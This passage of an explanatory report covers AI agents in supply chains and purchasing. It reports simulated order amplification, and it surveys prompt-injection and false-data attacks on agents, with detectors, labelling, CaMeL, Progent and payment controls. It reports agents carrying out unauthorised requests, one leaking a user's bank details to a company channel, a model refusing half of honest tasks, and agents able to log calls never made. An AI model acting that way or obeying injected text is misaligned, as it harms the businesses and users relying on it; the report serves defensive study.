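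*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found larger swings. Three small models each ran a chain of four companies for 12 rounds, with three sequences of customer demand. Each model played each sequence once normally and once with a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three rounds. The table gives the average bullwhip ratios at the two ends of the chain.

| Who placed the orders | Retailer | Supplier | Retailer, with fire | Supplier, with fire |
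|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |
| Textbook restocking formula | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| Copying each incoming order | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |

Much of the amplification came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then bought a large lot, although the game had no fixed cost per order that batching would reduce. The amplification had little effect on customers, because every model's chain met at least 94% of customer demand in every game.

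Joo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol in normal conditions and got a very different result. The average ratio was below 1 at every company in all four chains.

The type of demand probably explains part of this difference. In their simulation, customers bought anything from zero to eight units a day, so a company that ordered a steady four would easily keep its ratio below 1. Amar's customers bought about 12 units a round, give or take three, so even modest batching produced a high ratio. But demand can't explain all of it, because Jiang and colleagues also used the range from zero to eight, and their agents' orders typically varied about two to three times as much as demand. They also used older models and different prompts.

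A company's own instructions can also change how much its agents amplify orders. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), agents told to avoid running out of stock amplified orders most, and agents told to balance the costs amplified them least.

### Repeating the same run

A single test of an ordering agent can be badly misleading. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) had models play a 25-week Beer Game 30 times, with the same prompts and customer demand each time. The last column gives the standard deviation of the cost as a share of its mean.

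| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

On average, supply chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 33% less than those run by student teams, and Qwen's cost 77% less. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average and well above the students' average.

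Orders differed more between runs at each step up the chain. In the Qwen games, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, while the factory's varied widely. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

Amar reran GPT-6 Luna's fire games with the same demand sequences. In one game, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8.0 in the first run and 134.2 in the second. Across the first set of games, the fire appeared to hardly affect the factory's orders, but across the second, it appeared to make the factory's bullwhip ratio about six times as high.

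Some of the early results were also wrong because the program recorded an order of zero when a model failed to answer. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round. A purchasing system that treated a failed reply as a decision to buy nothing would make the same mistake with real orders.

### Spending limits, training and shared information

The simplest safeguard Long and colleagues tested capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. It reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%, and cut the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. Elsewhere, the paper gives a saving of only 3% for Qwen and doesn't explain the difference. The other models saved between 25% and 41%.

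The researchers knew total demand in advance, which a real company does not. A cap based on a poor forecast could block a large order the company needed, or be too loose to stop a bad one.

Training Qwen on simulated chains worked better still, giving an average cost of 952 and a worst cost of 1,353. In this setup, one shared model learned from the results of all four companies. When each company's model trained separately on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent companies may be unwilling to share their costs, so the method seems most practical for a group that owns several stages of its supply chain.

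Asking the model for the same order 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the runs more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a sound ordering strategy, so repeated answers tended to contain the same mistakes.

The studies disagree about the effects of sharing information. Jiang and colleagues found that orders became steadier with all four models when agents could see the other companies' stock and backlogs. Long and colleagues found that telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, but that sharing figures on stock or goods in transit often made the bullwhip effect worse. The studies used different models, prompts and demand patterns, so a company would have to test its own agents before deciding what to share with them.

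Upgrading one company's agent can also hurt the supply chain as a whole. When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger reasoning model to a single company upstream of the retailer, that company's costs fell, so it would have had good reason to be pleased with the upgrade, but the chain's total costs rose.

### Early warnings that raised costs

The main experiment by Joo and colleagues tested whether agents could make good use of a storm warning. Goods moved from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, which supplied a wholesaler and a retailer. A first warning on day 11 gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days from day 17. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port closed in half of all cases, and the stated probabilities were accurate.

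A three-day closure would cost the importer about 12 units of supply. At a 50% risk, a simple formula therefore adds six units to the importer's stock target:

extra stock = probability of closure × days closed × average daily demand

In tests on 1,000 demand sequences, adding half that amount worked best, but it lowered the chain's cost by only about 1%. The language models played ten of those sequences. The second column compares their extra orders with the formula's when the update pointed towards the port. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the study's cost figures.

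| Model | Extra orders (formula = 1) | Change in expected cost due to warnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | +3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | +16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | +7% |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but the warnings raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten sequences. On average the warnings didn't save any of the four chains money even when the port did close.

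In most of the chains, the wholesaler and the retailer also stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly. This could pull goods away from the importer, the only company the closure cut off. It hurt Sonnet's chain most. Sonnet's agents gave little weight to goods already on order, and at two of the four companies they ordered more when more was on the way. When ordering, the other three models took into account between 47% and 90% of the goods on the way, more than Sterman's human players did.

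All four models ran with a low reasoning setting and might do better with a higher one. But *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang et al., 2025) also found overreaction to early warnings in a simulated drug market. When the regulator warned of possible shortages instead of waiting to confirm them, stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, and total supply hardly changed. One agent represented all the hospitals, so the experiment didn't test how separate buyers would compete for the same drug.

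### Many shippers with the same favourite carrier

Ezaki and colleagues simulated a freight market in which AI agents made similar choices without any shared event, unlike the typhoon agents, which were all reacting to the same news. Fifty shippers, run by small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, chose among 20 carriers for 30 days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room.

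When the OpenAI agents could choose from all 20 carriers, the most popular carrier got 14 to 37 of the 50 first choices on day one, depending on the run. Models from all three vendors chose the same carrier most often when given the same set. In the example the study describes, that carrier was the cheapest of the highly reliable ones. The study has no human comparison, and people might well have picked the same carrier.

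The market partly corrected this concentration. The most popular carrier filled up, turned loads away and raised its price, so shippers moved to other carriers. The share of first choices going to the three most popular carriers fell from 79% to 42%, still well above the 18% that random choice would produce. The average price for shippers rose by about 80% in the process.

The length of the list also affected the share of first choices that went to the top three carriers. With OpenAI's model, their share ended at 26% to 31% when each shipper saw up to ten carriers, 40% when it saw 15 and 43% when it saw 20. Their share reached 51% with Google's model and the full list, but stayed between 25% and 31% at every length with Anthropic's.

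The OpenAI agents chose the favourite 57% of the time when it appeared on a list of three, but only 14% of the time on a list of 20. However, a list of 20 always included it, so many more shippers could choose it on the same day.

Showing how much room each carrier had left reduced the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and doubled the shippers' gain. Dividing the shippers among the three AI vendors had no clear effect, but the experiment had only five runs and could have missed a moderate one. Buying AI from different vendors may therefore give companies less variety than they expect.

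All 50 shippers used almost the same prompt, differing only in the stated priority, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the day-one result as an upper limit. Real companies have different contracts, software and instructions. Shippers that all ranked the 20 carriers with the same fixed scoring formula did worse than the AI shippers, finding trucks for only 23% of loads, compared with about 90%.

If the favourite carrier had gone out of business or been taken over by a thief, many shippers would have had the same problem on the same day. The simulation includes neither event. Its carriers always deliver the loads they accept, and a poor reliability score affects only their ratings.

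### What the simulations say about attacks

None of these supply-chain simulations includes an attacker. The Beer Games run by Jiang and colleagues and by Long and colleagues had no supply disruptions, and neither did the freight market. Customer demand did suddenly double in the standard game that Long and colleagues used. Amar added a fire, Cui and colleagues added production failures, and Joo and colleagues added a possible port closure with honest but uncertain warnings.

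*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulated a trading market that included hostile AI agents, the most effective of which reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%. Earlier versions of the hostile agents had little effect because the honest agents trusted the public record of trades over unverified claims. The simulation covered a trading market rather than a supply chain, so the result doesn't show how damage would pass from one company to the next.

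Agents that overreact to an accurate warning would probably also overreact to a forged one if they believed it. But every warning in the typhoon experiment was genuine, and the agents had no way to check one, whereas a real importer could phone the port. The experiment measured what agents do after they accept a warning, so a company can't use it to judge how easily its own agent would accept a false one.

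The variation between runs would also make attacks hard to measure. With GPT-5 mini's 45% variation, the average costs of two sets of 30 runs could differ by 20% by chance. An experiment of that size could miss an attack that raised costs by 10%. A company would also struggle to tell whether an attack caused a strange order, because agents sometimes place strange orders when nobody has tampered with them.

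### Three ways a failure could spread

The best-documented way for a cyberattack on a company to harm its customers is to take down the company's systems so that they can't get goods, as happened after NotPetya. The fourfold loss estimate applies only to this kind of stoppage. The fire in Amar's experiment simulates a stoppage, but the experiment used only three demand sequences, so the effect was too uncertain to measure.

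False data could also pass from one company to another. Suppose a false sales figure leads a retailer's agent to order 1,000 valves instead of 100. The wholesaler receives a genuine order from the customer's real account, and if it calls to check, the retailer's system will confirm it. The wholesaler then orders more from the factory. Criminals already deceive individual companies with false documents, and the Beer Game shows how suppliers further up the chain can misread honest orders. None of these simulations tested whether a deliberate falsehood would spread through several companies' AI agents, so this is still only an inference.

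A spending cap like the one Long and colleagues used should limit the damage from a false order as well as from a bad decision, but only if the false order can't change the information used to set the cap. If the wholesaler calculated its cap from incoming orders, a false order for 1,000 valves would raise the cap.

Finally, similar agents could react the same way without passing anything to each other. Fifty shippers could choose the same carrier, or every company in a chain could stockpile after the same port notice. So far, the evidence that AI purchasing agents do this comes from simulations, although people have long hoarded goods when they expect a shortage. An attacker might exploit this behavior with one false public notice that many companies' agents read, but that too is only an argument. Keeping the companies' computer networks separate, which helps against malware like NotPetya,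 would not help here, because each agent would read the notice itself.

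## Can agents be made to ignore instructions in documents?

AI agents do not reliably ignore instructions in the documents they read, so prompt injection can still cause harm. Developers have trained models to ignore such instructions, built detectors for injected text, and labelled outside text as untrusted. These methods stop some attacks, but none can establish whether a supplier who asks for payment to a new account is telling the truth. Limiting what an agent can do after it reads a document works more reliably, though general-purpose agents complete fewer tasks under such limits.

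### Why a model can't always tell

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can block every attack without also blocking some honest requests. They borrow from a theory of privacy which holds that sharing information is appropriate or not depending on the setting, including who sends it, who receives it and on what conditions. Applied to agents, the argument has four premises:

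1. Whether an agent should act on a request depends on its context, such as who sent it and on whose authority. The wording alone doesn't settle the matter.
2. A useful agent has to act on some claims that arrive in documents. If an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, an agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.
3. An attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true.
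4. The agent can't check every such claim before it has to decide.

If all four hold, an honest email and a fraudulent one will sometimes give the agent exactly the same evidence. Suppose a supplier writes that it has changed banks, and the agent can't tell whether the message is genuine. If p is the probability that the agent changes the account, then

chance of obeying a criminal + chance of refusing an honest supplier = p + (1 − p) = 1

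An agent that has no evidence to distinguish genuine requests from false ones will accept both at the same rate, p. If p is 90%, it accepts 90% of the false requests. Lowering p to 10% makes it refuse 90% of the genuine ones. Better training can change p, but the rates of false acceptance and wrongful refusal will still add up to 100%.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved that such look-alike cases exist in every workplace, and that a trustworthy check would remove the ambiguity. Purchasing departments have several such checks. A goods receipt can reveal a false quantity, and a call to a known number can reveal a fraudulent change of bank details. A freight broker has fewer ways to check a six o'clock evening email reporting that the customer wants the load delivered elsewhere.

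Accepting a false bank change is also worse than refusing a genuine one. It could lose the company $47,500, while a refusal delays a payment until somebody phones the supplier. The argument is strong against an agent that must decide everything alone, but a company can set p to zero for bank changes and have a person handle them.

### Tests with false permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested these ideas on an email assistant that could send replies. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine.

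Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The detectors read only the email, which contained nothing to show whether the permission was real. A person with only the email would have had the same trouble, so the result supports the first premise more than it discredits the detectors.

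The researchers also compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails containing a false claim of permission, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. The training seems to have made the problem worse. But the false claim had little effect. Without it, Llama still replied to 49.8% of the emails and SecAlign to 85.1%, so the problem was mainly that both models sent replies too readily.

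Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier competition. Llama flagged 89.8% of them as suspicious, as its instructions required, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. A company would want those warnings because a criminal whose email fails to fool the agent may try a clerk next.

Attack emails that another model had refined got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with up to 45 attempts in each, compared with under 1% for the original emails. Most of the refined emails relied on false evidence that the user had already agreed. Unchanged, they also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

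The attacking model had a copy of the assistant's standing instructions, which a stranger would not normally have. The assistant also could not check what the user had actually written. A company's mail system keeps sent messages, so ordinary software could make that check. Many of these attacks would probably fail if it did.

Some mistakes happened without an attacker. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request within the agent's authority and another outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user had explicitly said that messages to outsiders needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

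Precise instructions from the user also help against attackers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked than when the user named the action. An employee who tells an agent to "deal with the supplier mail" therefore takes a bigger risk than one who tells it to enter the invoices.

### Training, detectors and labels

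Model training has clearly made attacks less successful on standard tests. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without other defences, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o, 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against SecAlign. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) used a version of the benchmark in which several agents share the work. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1 and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and none of 949 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5.

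Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against interpreting the zero as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. A low rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded 2.1% of the time, but the model completed only 28% of the legitimate tasks, so it may not have been capable enough to carry out the attackers' instructions either.

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 honest tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. The same study reports that it completed 69% of them, so either it finished some tasks it had refused or the two figures count different runs. An accounts-payable agent that refused half of all genuine invoices would be useless, even though it would be secure.

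A company that rents a model can't retrain it, as *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it depends on the vendor to train the model to ignore instructions in documents. The company can add a detector that reads each document before the agent does. Shi and colleagues tested three detectors on AgentDojo and found all of them ineffective, with many missed attacks and many false alarms.

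Detectors have even more trouble with false information, because an inflated price looks like any other price. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 injected instructions (34.9%) but none of 108 attacks that used false data. This gap is serious for purchasing because false facts worked better than injected instructions in the Purdue experiments with supplier documents.

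Software can also label outside text by putting markers around the supplier's email and instructing the model to treat everything between them as information, not as orders. This is easy to add and requires no retraining, but it works only if the model follows the label. Shi and colleagues found that three similar defences, which marked or reworded parts of the prompt, gave little protection on a second benchmark called ASB. Labelling also doesn't distinguish an honest supplier's email from one sent by a criminal using that supplier's mailbox.

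Defences generally score worse when attackers adapt to them, as Ma and colleagues found in tests of ten defences on five models.

### Limiting the damage from a fooled model

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that a system can be safe even if the model inside it is sometimes fooled. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable protection while they depend on current kinds of language model. They propose building narrower agents and describe six designs. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, the system must prevent that text from triggering a harmful action.

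| Design | How it works | What a hostile document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any document | Change the details of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about itself |
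| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the documents | Supply false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading any document, and the program handles the contents | Supply false values |
| Less context | Software removes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's request | Depends on what remains; the design mainly guards against hostile users |

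Their example of map-reduce is an agent that searches a company's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, injected text in any file could make it send confidential files to an attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Injected text can then at most cause its file to be counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also do without injection by writing the file as an invoice.

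All these designs give up some flexibility. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't change it when an invoice contains something unexpected, even if a good clerk would.

### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, combines the two-model and program-writing approaches. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to pay the valve supplier's invoice. A planning model that never reads the invoice writes a short program to get the order number from the invoice, find the order, look up the supplier's account and schedule the payment. A reading model with no tools extracts the order number. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before every use of a tool.

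Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. The rule would stop a payment to an account printed on an invoice, but it would also stop a company from paying the amount printed on an honest invoice. The company could get around this by calculating the amount from its own records, for example by multiplying the 950 valves it received by the agreed price of $50 each.

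Progent, the system Shi and colleagues built, is less strict. The agent works as usual, but every use of a tool must match a list of permitted actions, which might allow messages to only one named colleague. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. Ordinary software applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions and asks for approval before applying any that widen them. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

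With GPT-4o and Progent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time, down from 39.9% without it. On ASB the rate was 3.9%, down from 70.3%. The agent still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The tests automatically approved every request to widen the agent's permissions, so a careful reviewer would do better. But Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks in which false information steered the agent to a different, genuine hotel, because a person couldn't have spotted the falsehood either. A supplier's lie in its own quote would pose the same problem.

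*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo using 15 freely available models, 13 of them small, and reported much less favourable results. The running cost depends largely on the number of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
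| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

Progent and CaMeL both rely on a model to write the list or program that software then enforces, and the models often wrote these badly. Progent's lists let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL's programs were safe but often didn't run, and with one model they failed in 68% of tests.

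CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, avoids this by having ordinary code derive the rules from the tool descriptions. Before reading any document, the model commits to every action that changes something. Recipients and amounts must appear in the user's request. This works for an instruction to pay a named supplier $47,500. If the instruction were to pay this month's invoices, CapLite would stop and ask the user, because the amounts appear only in the documents. The tests counted such questions as failures.

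Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports "comparable task performance" to an unprotected agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks, while Progent completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of professional tasks, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The drop will probably keep shrinking because stronger models write better programs.

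It should also be lower for a purchasing agent. AgentDojo's users ask for something different each time, so a model has to write a new plan or set of rules for every request. An accounts-payable agent does the same few jobs thousands of times, so an engineer could write its rules once by hand. When Shi and colleagues wrote rules by hand for ASB, no attack succeeded. But none of these benchmarks measures how many real invoices such an agent would process correctly.

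Connecting one agent to another can weaken CaMeL's protection. Suppose an invoice agent summarises an invoice and puts the summary in a payment agent's instructions. Any injected text in the summary then reaches the payment agent as if a colleague had written it. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 0.2% of attacks succeeded with CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without it, and every attack that got past CaMeL worked this way. Passing outside text separately, where the second agent's planning model can't read it, cut the rate to zero but lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points.

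Separating the two models also doesn't make the values true. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, CaMeL without its rules on where data may go only cut the success rate of false-data attacks from 49.1% to 25.0%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related case that these designs don't settle, in which the user tells the agent to make a payment as a document directs. This leaves the decision to the document's author, with no separate record of what the user wanted. The paper calls this a "semantic limit" of such defences. Much the same happens when an agent pays a bill that has no purchase order.

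### An invoice reader with fixed fields

Most purchases do have an order, so a company can use a simple version of these designs. For example, the factory could use a language model only to read each invoice and fill in five fields, then have ordinary software check every field.

| Field | What the software accepts | What it compares the entry with |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | A number on the approved list | The supplier named in the purchase order |
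| Order number | The number of an open order | The company's own orders |
| Invoice number | A short code | Invoices already paid |
| Quantity | A whole number | The goods receipt |
| Unit price | An amount of money | The purchase order |

There is no field for bank details or comments. The model can't send mail or edit records. If the figures agree, the payment software takes the account number from the supplier master file, which the model can't change.

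Suppose a criminal takes over the valve supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with a new account number and injected instructions to update the master file and forward a competitor's quote. Even if the model tried to obey such instructions every time, it would have nowhere to put the account number and no tool for forwarding anything, so the $47,500 would still go to the real supplier.

The design can't stop a false quantity or price from being entered in the right field, which doesn't require prompt injection. It can only pass the figure on to a check, and some figures have nothing to check them against. The three-way match will catch a bill for valves that never arrived, but if the company tolerates price differences of 2%, a bill for 950 valves at $51 each instead of the agreed $50 will pass and cost it an extra $950. A carrier's $150 charge for keeping a driver waiting will also pass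 if the company accepts such charges and nobody recorded when the truck arrived.

The account number is also only as reliable as the master file, which a criminal may already have persuaded someone to change.

Honest suppliers are also at a disadvantage, because there is no field for a note saying that last month's credit still applies or that the supplier really has changed banks. A person must read such notes instead. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this trade-off. The company has moved the decision to somebody who can phone the supplier, rather than teaching its agent to recognise an honest bank change. Adding a comments field would save that person some work, but would reopen the route for injected text if another agent later read the comments.

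The same approach works less well for freight. A thief who wants the valves sent to another warehouse needs to falsify only the delivery address, and an agent that handles delivery changes must have a field for it. The software could accept only addresses the customer had already registered, which would play the same role as the supplier master file. That would work for a factory with three warehouses, but not for a builder who needs each load at a different site.

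## Payment checks, official guidance and who bears the loss

A false invoice that fools an agent costs the company nothing if an ordinary control stops the payment. Companies split the work of paying invoices among several people, set spending limits and phone suppliers before changing their bank details, and many banks check the payee's name. These controls can weaken when an agent does part of the work. If they all fail, a business usually has no right to a refund.

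### One login for several jobs

Under separation of duties, the person who adds a supplier can't also approve that supplier's invoices or release payments to it. A criminal must then deceive several people, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. Suppose two clerks each miss 10% of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If one agent with the same error rate does both checks and relies on the same email each time, close to 10% may get through.

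PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can undermine decades of financial controls by concentrating these powers in one identity. The ERP system may still require two approvals, but the second adds little protection if the same agent gives both.

Giving each step to a separate agent with its own login helps. But the same false information may mislead two agents built on the same model, so a person or a fixed software rule should handle at least one step.

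Connections shared between agents can expose private data even without an attacker. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells the case of Shane Mac, a software company's chief executive, who gave a personal finance agent read-only access to his bank accounts. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his own agents. It posted his balance and largest expenses to a company channel with a similar name, because all his agents shared the same connections and one of them had access to the company's chat system. Read-only access kept the agent from moving money but did not stop it from sharing his account details.

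### Spending limits and phone calls

A limit on each payment controls total spending only if payments take some effort to make. An agent with a $5,000 limit could make 100 payments of $4,900 in a few minutes, for a total of $490,000. The company also needs a daily limit on total payments and a limit for each supplier, and the payment software should enforce them.

An agent asked to phone a supplier and "confirm the change" of bank details might take the number from the email requesting the change, as staff at one company in the AFP survey did. Software can prevent this by taking the number from the supplier master file, but the agent must not be able to edit that number, or a criminal could have it changed first.

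The company also needs proof that the call took place. An agent's "confirmed by phone" note isn't proof, because the agent can write it even if nobody called. A person could make the call and record the result in a field that the agent can't edit.

### The bank's name check

A payee check compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. In the valve example, the bank would warn the factory that the new account doesn't belong to the supplier. Britain's largest banks introduced the check in 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) estimated the check's effect on the scams it could plausibly prevent, including invoice and mandate fraud. It compared banks that had introduced the check with banks that hadn't, from the third quarter of 2020 onward.

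| Change up to | Value of scams | Number of scams |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

Some of the early benefit may have come from criminals moving to other banks. Suppose banks with the check and banks without it each receive £100 of scam payments, and criminals then move £10 from the first group to the second. The first group now receives £90 and the second £110, so the check appears to have cut fraud by 18% although the total hasn't changed. The regulator saw some evidence of this shift. Banks without the check received 15–20% of the relevant scams by value, but handled less than 5% of transactions.

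Wider coverage leaves criminals fewer unchecked payments to exploit. *Learnings from Europe's Fight Against Payment Fraud* (Crawford, 2025) reports that the check now covers more than 99% of payments on Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system. Crawford works for Pay.UK, which runs the service. Reported British cases of invoice and mandate fraud roughly halved between 2020 and 2025. The check may have helped, but banks introduced other protections in the same period.

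The evidence on honest mistakes is clearer. The value of accidentally misdirected payments fell by 35% in the first full year. This makes sense, because in these cases no fraudster is persuading the payer to ignore a warning.

The European Union's instant payments regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check since October 2025. The bank must warn the payer about a mismatch before the payer authorises the transfer, but it must still let the payer go ahead. Businesses may opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, which is how many companies pay their suppliers. A business that opts out gets no warning about a false account in the batch.

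An agent has to decide what to do with the warning, and most warnings are harmless. *Verification of Payee* (2025), from Luxembourg's bankers' association ABBL, reports that in the country's first results 60% of checks gave a full match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while 7% could not be completed. In the first month, 80% of 180 million French transactions gave a full or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*.

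Fraud is far rarer than these mismatches. The ECB puts it at 0.001% of the value of credit transfers in 2024. If one transfer in 100,000 were fraudulent, about 14,000 of every 100,000 transfers would produce a "no match" at Luxembourg's rate, and at most one of those would be the fraud. A criminal could easily explain the mismatch by email, for example by saying that the account belongs to a parent company. A safer rule is for software to hold every payment with no match until a person has called the supplier. The company would need to make this call only once for each honest supplier whose registered name differs from the name on its invoices.

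Public opinion of the check is favourable in Latvia. In a February 2026 survey reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of the population had noticed it, and half of those said that such checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. The answers don't separate fraud from typing errors, and the survey covered the public rather than finance departments.

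American companies have less of this protection. US plans for payee checks were still taking shape in October, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026).

### What it costs to have a person look

In Agentic Commerce Bench, Srivastava and Paul assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times the median payment of $0.007. At that price, running their detectors on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at 10 cents per review, checking would have cost too much. They estimate that checking starts to pay for itself at a median payment of about $0.05.

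A $1 review of a $50,000 invoice would cost 0.002% of the amount. A proper check would cost more, but not enough to matter. If a clerk who costs the company $60 an hour spends ten minutes on the invoice, the review costs $10, or 0.02%.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the price. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, five of them false, and its detector flags all five along with 6.5% of the genuine ones. Srivastava and Paul measured that false-positive rate on simulated traffic, so a detector for real invoices could do better or worse.

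honest invoices flagged = 9,995 × 0.065 ≈ 650

share of alerts that are real = 5 / (5 + 650) ≈ 0.8%

At ten minutes each, the 655 reviews take 109 hours and cost about $6,550 a month. Stopping a single $50,000 payment would pay for more than seven months of reviews. But the reviewer faces about 31 alerts each working day and sees a false invoice only about once every four days. Someone who approved every alert without reading it would be right 99.2% of the time and get fewer complaints from suppliers waiting to be paid, so approval can easily become routine.

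A real detector would also miss some false invoices. Srivastava and Paul's detector caught 44% of the simulated frauds at the setting that flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. The reviewer would therefore see about two of the five false invoices, or one in every 300 alerts. A stricter setting, meant to flag no more than 1% of honest sessions, caught 26% of the frauds. With that setting, the company would get about 100 false alarms a month and catch one false invoice, occasionally two.

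Buying more detectors can make the overload worse. According to Srivastava and Paul, seven detectors that each flagged 10% of honest traffic would together send 47% of it to review. In the illustration, this would be about 4,700 invoices a month.

It may be better to reserve human checks for rare events that can redirect a lot of money. If the same company gets 40 requests a month to change a supplier's bank details, phoning about each one for 15 minutes would take ten hours a month. The calls wouldn't catch an inflated price, but they would cover the step that most supplier fraud depends on, and the caller would have a specific question to ask.

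### What finance staff say

People already let unusual payments through. Yooz, which sells invoice-handling software, surveyed 750 Americans in finance, accounting or accounts payable. In the survey, 49% said they had "approved or almost approved" an unusual request without extra verification because it seemed to come from a trusted source (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams*). That figure combines people who approved a request with people who stopped in time, and some of the requests may have been genuine.

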